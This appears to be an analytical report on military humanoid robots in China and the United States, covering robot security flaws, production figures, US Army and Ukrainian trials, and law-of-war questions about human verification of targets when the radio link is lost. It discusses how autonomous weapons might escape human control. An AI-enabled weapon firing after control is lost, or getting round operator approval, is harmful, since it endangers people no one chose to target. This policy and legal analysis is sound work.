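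The problems extend beyond one model. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of published research, found that security varied widely among manufacturers and that Boston Dynamics' Spot was generally treated as the benchmark. Unitree's humanoids and quadrupeds share software and online services, so a flaw in one may affect the other. The survey lists flaws that could let outsiders command several Unitree models, and an older flaw that allowed remote surveillance through the Go1. Military customers also face risks when they buy from other manufacturers. In October 2025, a Spanish government security center disclosed significant vulnerabilities in a quadruped that allied armed forces use for reconnaissance and guarding perimeters.

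Data going to servers in China is a smaller concern for the PLA than for a foreign army. The PLA could also keep the robots on an isolated network, where the transfers would fail. But any unplanned radio transmission may help an enemy find a unit, and if engineers didn't write the software, they can't easily be sure they have removed every function that causes such transmissions.

Anyone can buy a G1, take it apart and look for faults without alerting its maker. If the PLA used modified commercial robots, its opponents could study similar machines years before a war. These studies cover commercial robots, though, and don't show whether Norinco's Fuxi or the Zhuhai prototypes have the same faults.

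### Is five to ten years realistic?

The NUDT researchers and Malcolm Davis look five to ten years ahead, and a Chinese robotics developer gave the same range for humanoid soldiers in CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed the same period with Sky News in September. CSET's *Will China deploy humanoid robots to fight?* (2026) lists the interview's topics, including China's use of robots to signal military strength, but doesn't give a forecast by Bresnick.

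Davis meant practical battlefield systems, whereas the Sky News interview asked whether humanoids might appear on the battlefield at all. The second standard is easier to meet, since an American company had already sent two humanoids to Ukraine for testing in February 2026. Davis's range seems reasonable for teleoperated humanoids that guard bases or handle dangerous materials, but optimistic for clearing an enemy-held building, which would require progress on nearly every problem at once. Walking is improving fast, but batteries are improving slowly, and better radios give an enemy a reason to build better jammers.

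Wang Yonghua's three conditions for mass military use are a better test than a date. China is closest to meeting his condition of industrial-scale production. *2026人形机器人产业展望* ("Outlook for the humanoid robot industry in 2026"; Ren, Zheng and Zhou, 2026) cites an estimate of 18,000 Chinese humanoids shipped in 2025, more than seven times the 2024 figure, and a forecast of 62,500 for 2026. Some people in the industry expected production of 100,000 or more. Published counts for the first half of 2026 differ so much that shipments may be well behind or well ahead of the 62,500 forecast.

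Ordinary robots have become cheaper. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense institute, parts for Western humanoids cost nearly three times as much as parts for Chinese ones. The commentary also says that American makers together sold fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025, while the Chinese company AgiBot alone sold more than 5,000. But a military version could remain expensive because civilian factories have little reason to mass-produce armor, jam-resistant radios or electronics hardened against electromagnetic pulses. The walking studies partly address Wang's concerns about movement, but perception and intelligence in unfamiliar places remain much less certain.

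Wu asks in the full title of the October China Youth Daily article whether humanoids on the battlefield are a "gimmick or trend", and leans toward a trend. One reason is that militaries have long used ground robots, including about 4,000 uncrewed ground platforms that American forces used in Iraq for patrols, mine clearance and other dangerous work. Another is that armies are short of people. Wu notes that the US Army met only 75 percent of its recruitment target in 2022, that Japan's forces usually have 15,000 to 17,000 vacancies, and that the Czech military met 56 percent of its target in 2021. None of these figures concerns China, and a recruitment shortage is a reason to want robots of any shape, not just humanoids.

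Wu also thinks humanoids have an advantage in concealment, because their heat can look almost identical to a soldier's on an infrared camera. That might make them good decoys, but an enemy looking for soldiers would shoot at them. Wu credits them with more stamina than people but lists limited battery life among their main weaknesses. Motors don't get tired, but by The Paper's figures a soldier can easily outlast a humanoid that has no spare battery.

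## American humanoid trials and the evidence from Ukraine

Power supply is a problem for the US Army too. In September 2026 it named five winners in a competition for military humanoids. Two of them make power systems, and only one built a robot.

### The Army's competition

The Army's xTech program runs prize contests to find civilian technology that soldiers could use. An Army notice by Hepburn (2025), *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, gives the entry period as 6 August to 1 October 2025. Reuters also dates the launch to 2025. Wu puts the launch in September 2026, probably confusing it with the final.

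The Army wanted prototypes of "militarized humanoids capable of working alongside Soldiers" and wanted to know how good the technology already was. Baptista lists the intended roles as reconnaissance, security, obstacle clearing, hazardous-material operations, and attack and defense in cities. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) adds logistics and bomb disposal. The list is similar to the Chinese one, which also includes urban assault.

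Companies first submitted a five-page paper. The Army could choose up to ten finalists, with up to six offering complete humanoids and up to four offering subsystems such as sensors or power units, and pay each $25,000. In the final it could award $75,000 to each of two robots and $30,000 to each of three subsystems. These awards add up to the advertised $490,000. Up to $1.25 million more was available for follow-on contracts, which the government "may" award, according to Hepburn's notice.

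The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. The Taiwanese news service SUN Media and the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which both relayed the Army's announcement, give 103 as the number of entries, though Wu treats it as a shortlist. Nine finalists demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, which left little time to find out how often it breaks down. The Army named the winners on 11 September, according to a Pentagon release carried by Targeted News Service.

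InternetUA describes the five winners:

- The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) showed a humanoid with ballistic protection and actuators that can take impacts.
- ACEs Group built a power system for humanoids that stores energy and can be scaled up.
- Hydroplane showed a light, portable generator for places where supplies are hard to deliver.
- RAS Labs made fingertip sensors that detect pressure, an object's shape and whether it is slipping.
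- Velocity Explorations wrote software that turns a commander's intent into specific actions for a robot.

The rules allowed two robots and three subsystems, but four of these five products look like subsystems. Either the Army changed the split, or one of the four companies entered a complete robot. Either way, the judges gave most of the prizes to parts that would be just as useful on other machines. A generator can charge a tracked robot, and fingertips that sense an object slipping would improve a bomb-disposal arm.

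SUN Media reports that the joint military group that ran the contest with xTech now plans to research the power and energy limits that could hold back humanoids and other robots. None of the accounts of the contest's result mentions an order for humanoids.

### Alex

The winning robot, Alex, is about 179 centimeters tall, weighs 85 kilograms and can move at 1.5 meters per second or more, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. That is a brisk walk, about an eighth of the average speed of the winner in Beijing's 100-meter final. IHMC designed Alex to operate for over two hours on a battery and to keep handling loads of at least 15 kilograms.

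TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) says Alex has 29 joints and uses lightly geared motors, an approach similar to that of the American research on robot dogs. Alex combines AI with human control. The reports of the contest don't specify how the two divide the work, or which bullets the armor can stop. Armor that stops a pistol round may not stop a rifle round, so Wu's word "bulletproof" could overstate its protection.

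It is also unclear whether Alex always has legs. In *Meet 'Alex'*, Curry (2026) wrote in April that the new robot had "ditched legs" and that its makers were concentrating on manipulation, perception and teleoperation. The version in ETNews sounds complete, since it has a full adult height and a walking speed. A common layout of six joints in each leg, seven in each arm and three in the waist also comes to 29. IHMC may well have built both versions, but if the one at Quantico had no legs, it wasn't a humanoid in the sense used here.

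The Office of Naval Research funds Alex through a multiyear project, according to Rick's Blog. Robert Griffin, who leads the team, said the idea was to push the robot "to go outside of the lab". Alex builds on Nadia, the humanoid that needed over a minute to cross 5.3 meters of rough ground.

Wu writes that the Army selected Alex for trials in high-risk battlefield missions. The Army's announcement, as InternetUA relays it, supports only the claim that Alex won a prize in a contest meant to find promising commercial approaches and set a technical baseline.

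### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

No one else is known to have taken a humanoid robot as close to a war as Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024. In February 2026 the company sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. The Phantom is 1.8 meters tall and weighs 82 kilograms, according to TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025).

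Accounts of the robots' task differ. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, relayed a Time report that the robots initially went to support frontline reconnaissance. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) and Wu also describe reconnaissance. But Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, said in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* that the test focused solely on "supply pickup". Foundation may have planned for reconnaissance and then tried something easier. Pathak's account is more believable because it is specific and because a company selling robot soldiers has no obvious reason to understate what its test involved.

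The closed demonstration took place at an undisclosed site. Pathak said the aim was to show that the robots could carry supplies in from outside, so that a soldier would not have to go out and risk getting shot. According to The Next Web, Foundation conducted the tests with Ukrainian officials and had US government support. Those officials are the most likely independent witnesses, but the reports quote none of them. Pathak said there was "significant interest".

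No published account gives the number of trips, the distance, the time taken, or how often the robots fell or needed help. The test shows that two humanoids carried things in a country at war, but not whether they could do so reliably or under fire. Pathak said explosions were audible during the visit, but that is not evidence that the robots could work in a trench.

The robots' limits are better documented. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which summarizes a CNBC report, says the MK-1 carries only about 20 kilograms, isn't waterproof and lacks the battery life for large-scale use. The MK-1 that Foundation showed to a BBC reporter had no battery, weak hands and no proper wrists, and it couldn't get up after a fall, according to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a reprint of the BBC's article.

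The Phantom on display had no battery, but TechCentral.ie describes batteries in the robot's torso, so Foundation may have built the robots in different configurations or removed the battery from that one. If the two in Ukraine ran on a cable from a generator or a wall socket, the test involved a much simpler job than bringing in supplies from a road.

Weapons feature heavily in the company's publicity. In The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a Phantom brandishes a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle. Levytska turns this into a claim that the robot "can operate" small arms, up to and including M-16s. Holding a replica doesn't show that a robot can aim, absorb recoil, reload or clear a jam, and the Phantom's makers admit that it has no proper wrists. Pathak told Business Insider that pulling a trigger was still part of a major unsolved problem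 with robot hands.

### Foundation's targets and contracts

Foundation's production targets are very large and keep changing. OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* reported a target of 10,000 robots in the following year. In December 2025, TechCentral.ie reported a target of 50,000 by 2027. Ratopati's *Foundation Robotics Develops 'Phantom' Humanoid Robot for Military and Civilian Use* later reported a target of at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027, with an eventual cost below $20,000 each. These are all the company's own figures. For comparison, the RUSI commentary put total American humanoid sales in 2025 at fewer than 500.

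The known contracts are far too small to pay for such numbers. Foundation has received government research contracts worth $24 million to test robots in inspection, logistics and weapons-related tasks for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* calls the $24 million "a research agreement, not a production order". Militarnyi puts the current price of a Phantom at about $150,000, so the whole sum would buy about 160 robots. Fifty thousand would cost $7.5 billion at that price, and $1 billion even at $20,000 each.

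Wu mentions the contracts with the three services and the plan for 50,000 robots in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that the Pentagon had ordered the robots.

The contracts have also drawn political criticism over how Foundation got them. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, became the company's chief strategy adviser in March 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids".

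Foundation promises the next model will fix most of the MK-1's faults. According to the BBC report, the MK-2 will be weatherproof, run for about six hours and get up after a fall. Militarnyi says it will carry about 40 kilograms, twice as much as the MK-1, while Wu says 80 kilograms. RBC-Ukraine expected it to arrive in Ukraine for testing at the end of 2026. In late October, however, Wu gave its launch date as April 2027, which would make a test in 2026 unlikely unless Foundation sent a prototype.

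Pathak told CNBC that Foundation wanted its technology in the US military, and if necessary in frontline conflict zones, within 12 to 18 months. Pathak told Business Insider that complex missions, such as seizing a person, were five to ten years away. The two timelines are compatible if the early robots do only simple tasks such as carrying boxes.

### What Ukraine's other robots do

Baptista notes that non-humanoid robots already carry supplies and retrieve casualties in Ukraine. According to Wu, uncrewed forces have partly made up for both Russia's and Ukraine's shortages of soldiers. The Phantom trials therefore tested humanoids on a job that simpler machines had already been doing in the same war.

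Four-legged robots reached Ukraine before humanoids did. Fortune's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024), an AFP report, describes robots that could look for mines or carry up to 7 kilograms of ammunition or medicine. One of the people involved would not say how many were in use. If a robot was captured, its operator could erase its data with an emergency switch. Militarnyi warns that captured humanoids could also expose data, because they store and transmit a lot of information. But an erase command sent by radio would fail under jamming, so a robot would also need to detect its own capture and erase the data itself.

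A supply robot's value depends heavily on how often the enemy destroys it. If a robot costs *p*, carries *m* kilograms and has a probability *r* of being destroyed on each trip, the expected loss per kilogram carried is

c = p × r / m

Suppose a robot is destroyed on one trip in 20, an invented rate. A $150,000 Phantom carrying 20 kilograms would then cost $375 in lost robots per kilogram carried. A tracked robot that cost $20,000 and carried 100 kilograms, also invented figures, would cost $10 per kilogram. Even at Foundation's target price of $20,000, the Phantom would cost $50 per kilogram, because it would carry one-fifth as much as the tracked robot. A real comparison would need loss rates for both machines on the same routes, and Foundation has published none for the Phantom.

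The calculation leaves out unloading, where hands help most. A humanoid could save a soldier the short, dangerous trip out of a cellar to fetch the boxes. This seems to be the role Pathak had in mind, and it is much smaller than replacing infantry.

The US Army has also moved further with ground robots than with humanoids. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army selects Swarmbotics AI for autonomous robot swarms* reports that the Army chose the company to develop swarms of small, expendable ground vehicles with the 1st Cavalry Division, after soldiers evaluated autonomous systems at another xTech contest. In March 2026 the 2nd Cavalry Regiment hosted an 11-day contest for ground robots in Vilseck, Germany. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* reports that one of the five winners gained access to a ten-year contract on an Army marketplace. This isn't a purchase,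 but it gives units a way to buy the vehicle. The humanoid contest lasted two days and led to more work on batteries.

### The American and Chinese programs compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known money | $24 million in research contracts for Foundation; up to $1.25 million for contest winners | About $300,000 budgeted for a data system |
| Tests and demonstrations | Two Phantoms in Ukraine; nine companies at Quantico | NUDT's 2025 contest; prototypes for the Zhuhai air show |
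| Industry in 2025 | Fewer than 500 humanoids sold | About 95 percent of world shipments |
| Results of contests and tenders | Winners named, no test scores | No tender winners known |

The Foundation contracts are worth 80 times as much as the Chinese data system, but the gap mostly reflects what each country discloses. The Pentagon issues press releases about its prizes, and startups advertise their contracts to attract investors. A Chinese company that sold a humanoid to the PLA might be legally barred from mentioning it. Foreign reporters can therefore see much more of the American effort, which may explain some of the apparent American lead in testing.

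American openness also has limits. The Pentagon and the Army didn't comment for Baptista's investigation, and the Ukrainian demonstration was as closed as anything at NUDT. Nearly all the public evidence about the Phantom comes from its manufacturer, as it does for Norinco's Fuxi.

Wu thinks the US Army is ahead in military humanoids, while Baptista reports that the American robotics industry trails far behind China's in two-legged and four-legged machines. Both can be true, because the United States has the better-documented military trials and China has the factories. If humanoids turn out to be useful in war, the factories will probably matter more than the trials, because an army can organize a trial in months but would need years to build a supply chain. China's manufacturing advantage will be much less useful to the PLA if humanoids remain worse than tracked robots at most jobs.

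### How each side uses the other

Foundation uses China as a selling point. Pathak told Business Insider that the United States, Europe and their allies needed to be on alert because China was not having the same debate over military humanoids. According to Ratopati, he also argues that China is advancing rapidly and that Western countries should not fall behind. The argument also appears in a Fox Business headline, *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. The Army's launch notice, by contrast, gives soldiers' safety and fighting power as the reasons for the contest and doesn't mention China.

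The Chinese examples are weaker. Wu opens the October article with Alex and the Phantoms and treats them as signs of a possible trend. In April, *Humanoid robots poised for future warfare* (Mitchell, 2026), a short item for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented an American robotics executive's forecast of combat roles within a year as a sign of growing competition. Neither article argues that China must build military humanoids because America is doing so. But Wu's errors about the contest and the loose wording about the contracts make the American program look bigger and faster than it is. A Chinese official seeking money for robots could use them.

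Wu's article is also evidence against Pathak's claim that the debate is missing. Wu ends by asking whether leaders would start wars more casually if robots took most of the losses, and whether a captured humanoid would be a prisoner of war or equipment.

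## Who would decide to fire

PLA Daily discussed letting humanoids shoot people more than a year before it called for robotic "combatants". In the July 2025 article, it predicted that humanoids would move into primary combat and considered how a robot might get permission to fire on a living target, Baptista reports. A person would have to verify the target first. The NUDT assault study, published a month later, had no rule for opening fire.

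### One article or two?

PLA Daily sounds much more worried in another report from the same month. Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* describes an analysis in the newspaper by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, who wrote that large-scale, routine use of military humanoids could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths, and called for ethical and legal research. Their article came out on a Thursday, most likely 10 July, since other websites were repeating the story by 14 July.

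Dang and Baptista are probably describing the same article. The newspaper, month and subject match, and an article about legal limits on robots would naturally discuss permission to fire. But Baptista gives no title or author, and PLA Daily published other commentaries on humanoids that year, so it could have run two such articles in July. If both are describing the same article, its authors expected humanoids to fight and wanted rules in place first.

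The article is a signed analysis, not a PLA rule, and Dang notes that the newspaper didn't give the authors' affiliations.

Some retellings changed the warning. In Dang's translation, the killings could result from using the robots widely and routinely. A blog post, *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings* (2025), blamed "faulty robots", and ZeroHedge's *Watch Chinese Military Unveils Robot Murder Wolves* blamed malfunctioning ones. Better engineering might fix a fault, but a robot without faults can still kill the wrong person if its software or operator misjudges a scene.

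The authors wrote that military humanoids "clearly violate" the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. According to ZeroHedge, they proposed new principles under which combat robots would obey, respect and protect humans, within the laws of war. These principles conflict when a commander orders a robot to shoot someone. The authors also wanted built-in constraints to suspend or limit excessive force. Engineers can limit a robot's rate of fire or the area it may shoot into, but no sensor measures whether force is excessive.

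### From detection to the shot

Before an armed robot fires, its sensors have to detect something that might be a person. Software or an operator then identifies it as an enemy fighter, a civilian, a medic or a friendly soldier. If the rules require human verification, an operator looks at the image and confirms or rejects the target. The robot then aims, and the attack can still be aborted until it fires.

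| Step | Teleoperation | Human verification | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator watches the video | Robot | Robot |
| Identification | Operator | Robot suggests, operator checks | Robot |
| Decision to attack | Operator | Operator | Robot |
| Firing | Operator triggers the weapon | Robot, after approval | Robot |
| Abort | Operator doesn't fire | Operator, or robot if programmed to | Robot, or operator if there is a link |

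Under full autonomy, engineers still write the software and a commander decides to send the robot into a particular building, but no human chooses which person it shoots.

The rule in the July 2025 article, as Baptista summarizes it, leaves unclear what the operator verifies. The operator might confirm only that the sensors have found a living person instead of a dummy, or also that the person is an enemy whom the robot may lawfully attack. Only the second check would protect a civilian. The rule also leaves unclear whether approval covers one shot or lasts until the target is dead.

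Even a conscientious operator can approve the wrong target. In a hypothetical building with 5 fighters and 15 civilians, software that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly will flag, on average, 4.5 fighters and 1.5 civilians, so a quarter of the people it flags are civilians. An operator who catches two-thirds of these mistakes will still approve an attack on one civilian for every two buildings, on average. The same problem arises wherever civilians outnumber fighters. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions, particularly when they are in a hurry.

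The time available for each decision matters too. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds. That goal doesn't concern humanoids, but staffing would matter for them too. If the six robots in the NUDT scenario entered six rooms at once, a single operator could receive several requests within a few seconds.

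Some existing ground robots leave firing to the operator. The Chinese newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao wrote in July 2025 that Russia's Uran-9 works this way, but not because of a technical limitation. It asked whether a robot allowed to fire on its own might attack its own side, and whether it could tell medics, wounded people and civilians apart.

### What the law requires

The law of war applies to attacks with robots as it does to attacks with rifles. The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. China is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, accepts the basic rules below as binding customary law.

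Distinction means attackers may aim at fighters and military objects, but not at civilians. Carrying a weapon doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, because the person could be a police officer or a shopkeeper with a gun. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no agreed formula for comparing the two, so a programmer can't look up the right number. An army could order its robots never to fire when a civilian is in view, which would be stricter than the law. That order still wouldn't fully protect civilians who are out of view, because a rifle bullet can go through a thin wall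 and hit someone in the next room.

The absence of a soldier in the room also affects how much harm to civilians is justified. A soldier who fires back may be saving a comrade's life, but a robot that is alone may be saving only a machine, which justifies much less harm.

The law also protects people who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. They include prisoners, people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They keep this protection as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A fighter who is a lawful target can become protected within moments, so the operator's check has to be recent as well as correct.

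Only people can be combatants. The enemy can't prosecute combatants merely for fighting, and they become prisoners of war if captured. A robot has neither of these legal privileges because it is a weapon or a piece of military equipment, however human it looks. For existing machines, this also answers Wu's question about captured humanoids, since an army can keep the equipment it captures. But Wu was asking about a future robot that matched humans in everything except being organic, and the law has no separate category for such a machine.

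The soldier operating the robot is still a combatant, even from several kilometers away. An enemy may lawfully attack the control post.

### A wounded fighter after the link drops

A humanoid that needs human verification might enter a room and detect a man with a rifle. The operator identifies him as an enemy fighter and approves the shot, but a table blocks the robot's line of fire. Then jamming cuts the radio link, and another soldier shoots the man in the stomach. The man drops the rifle and sinks to the floor, with one hand on the wound and the other half raised.

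Shooting the man is unlawful if he can no longer defend himself or if his raised hand clearly shows surrender, even if the operator approves the shot. What the robot does next depends on a choice its designers made long before.

A purely teleoperated robot won't fire, because the command can't reach it. The man may still be in danger from soldiers outside, who have lost their view of the room and might throw in a grenade before entering.

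A robot that needs human verification could lose its link to the operator after receiving approval to fire. The robot holds its fire if the approval expires when the link drops. If the approval remains valid, the robot may move around the table and shoot a man whom the operator would now have spared.

The designers could compromise by letting approval last for a fixed time. If the chance that a target surrenders or becomes incapacitated is *q* in each second, the chance that this has happened after *t* seconds is

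P = 1 − (1 − q)^t

At an invented rate of 1 percent per second, the risk is 2 percent after 2 seconds and 26 percent after 30 seconds. The real rate would vary enormously and would be highest just after someone had been shot. A short limit would therefore be much safer, but it would make the robot less useful under jamming.

A fully autonomous robot would have to interpret the scene itself. It might recognize the dropped rifle and the half-raised hand. But a hand moving toward a wound can look like a hand reaching for a grenade, and an unconscious man makes no gesture. Some fighters also fake surrender in order to attack. This is a war crime, but an enemy who learned which pose stopped the robot might still use it.

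A rule that the robot never fires without a working link would protect the man best. It would also be a serious military disadvantage, because anyone with a good jammer could disarm the robots, so commanders might ask for approvals that last longer. A rule requiring human verification therefore offers little protection unless it also covers lost links, and Baptista's summary of the July 2025 article mentions no such provision.

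Even if the robot holds fire, someone has to accept the man's surrender, take away his rifle and treat his wound. In July 2025 Haixia Dushi Bao reported Ukraine's claim that a robot unit had captured Russian soldiers, and called it the first time human soldiers had surrendered to robots. Those robots had human operators who could see the surrender and respond to it. The man in this example has nobody to surrender to until the link returns or troops arrive.

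### Who answers for a wrongful killing

If an operator uses a robot to shoot a man they know is surrendering, the law treats it much like a killing with the operator's own rifle, because the same person sees the target, makes the decision and fires.

Responsibility is harder to assign under human verification. An operator who approved a shot at an obviously wounded person could be guilty of a war crime. But in the example above, the man was a lawful target when the operator approved the shot, and the operator couldn't withdraw the approval. Investigators would have to look at whoever allowed approvals to remain valid after the link was lost. A commander can be criminally responsible for ordering a crime, or for failing to prevent one when the commander knew or should have known that subordinates were about to commit it.

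If a fully autonomous robot kills someone who is surrendering, there may be no individual to convict. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and everyone involved may have expected the software to recognize a surrender. The state would still be responsible for violations by its armed forces and might owe compensation. The possibility that no one could be convicted is a serious objection to autonomous weapons, although human soldiers also make fatal mistakes that aren't crimes.

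A robot could make some investigations easier. Its cameras and logs might show what the operator saw, when approval arrived and when the weapon fired. That would help only if the army kept the recordings and let investigators see them.

### The Red Cross and the case for remote operators

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognize surrender. According to Baptista, the ICRC is concerned that recognizing surrender can depend on context, conduct and intent. A camera can record conduct, but intent has to be inferred, often from what happened a minute earlier or what people are shouting.

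Supporters of military robots reply that a remote operator can wait before firing. A soldier who comes through a door and sees a hand move has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot, and may die if the guess is wrong. An operator in another building risks only the robot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument for autonomous machines, which also don't need to shoot first to protect themselves.

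This is a good argument for teleoperation, but it doesn't address the ICRC's concern about weapons that choose their own targets, because a robot that waits longer still has to interpret what it sees.

Operators may not wait as long as the argument suggests, either. Their view can be narrow, delayed or obscured by smoke, and they may not hear someone calling out. A commander may be unwilling to lose a robot as expensive as the $150,000 Phantom. The operator's safety would protect surrendering fighters only if the rules let the operator lose the robot rather than fire when in doubt.

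Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because machines aren't human, including those who claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller has a point, since frightened or angry soldiers break the law too. But the ICRC's argument requires only that today's machines might fail often, not that machines can never comply, and no published test shows how well an armed humanoid recognizes surrender.

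Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) also argue, in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, that the human shape adds risks to human life, which defeats the purpose of sending robots to reduce deaths. Wu's point about infrared cameras suggests one such risk, that enemy troops who have learned to keep shooting at fallen robots may also shoot at wounded people they mistake for robots. A tracked robot would cause much less confusion.

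### Chinese and American rules

One official Chinese statement on human control was partly a criticism of the United States. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked China's defense ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang Bin, a ministry spokesperson, replied that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions would weaken ethical restraints and accountability, and could lead to a loss of control over the technology.

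The ministry's Chinese text says that people should take the lead in military uses of AI. Only the English text adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", and Baptista's summary of the Chinese position matches that clause. Neither text defines control, which could mean approving every shot or just sending the robot out and being able to recall it, so the press statement is a poor guide to what a PLA operator would have to do.

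China gave a more detailed definition in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper divided these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and listed five traits of the unacceptable type. The table applies those traits to an armed humanoid when a person verifies its targets. The last column covers the case where the link to the operator has failed but the operator's approval is still valid.

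| Trait of an "unacceptable" weapon | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Has a sufficiently lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No | No, since a person approved the target |
| Impossible to stop once started | No | Yes, until the link returns |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No, if it attacks only the approved target |
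| Learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software is fixed | No, if its software is fixed |

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits. The verified humanoid is therefore well outside the category, even in the case of the wounded man. So is a fully autonomous humanoid with a working off switch or software that doesn't change in the field. Few armies would want a weapon that had all five traits, because it would endanger their own troops.

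China sets a stricter test for acceptable weapons. They may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A humanoid that was still allowed to fire after losing its communications link would fail this test without counting as "unacceptable". The paper doesn't settle what should happen to weapons in neither group.

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

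A humanoid with human verification would normally be semi-autonomous under these definitions. It would need a legal review and testing, but not the approval from senior officials that most new autonomous weapons need before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

The 2023 revision also helps when the link is lost. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a link, it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. The rule would protect the wounded man if the limits on the approval were tight enough, but a commander could set loose ones.

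The American directive is more useful to an engineer than China's public statements because it assigns reviews to particular officials and covers what the weapon should do when an attack doesn't go as planned. China may have equivalent internal rules that it hasn't published. The directive is only Pentagon policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The ICRC wants firmer limits than either country has accepted. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects users can't adequately understand or predict. The first ban would prohibit an autonomous humanoid built to shoot fighters, but not a teleoperated one. If an operator verified the robot's target, its legality would depend on whether the operator truly chose that target.

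### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the AP report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

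Most of the governments wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

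Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States may still turn the result into a binding protocol, but they would again need consensus.

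Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

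China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one, Bot Mutiny reports. The protocol would restrict China little if it banned only weapons that met China's 2022 definition, because none of the humanoids now under discussion meet it. Earlier in 2026, China, the United States, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. American officials said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference, but Bot Mutiny mentions no agreement between them.

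Existing law still applies during the talks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires China to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether using it would break international law. This review would cover an armed humanoid and its rule for what to do when it loses its communications link, but China doesn't have to publish the result.
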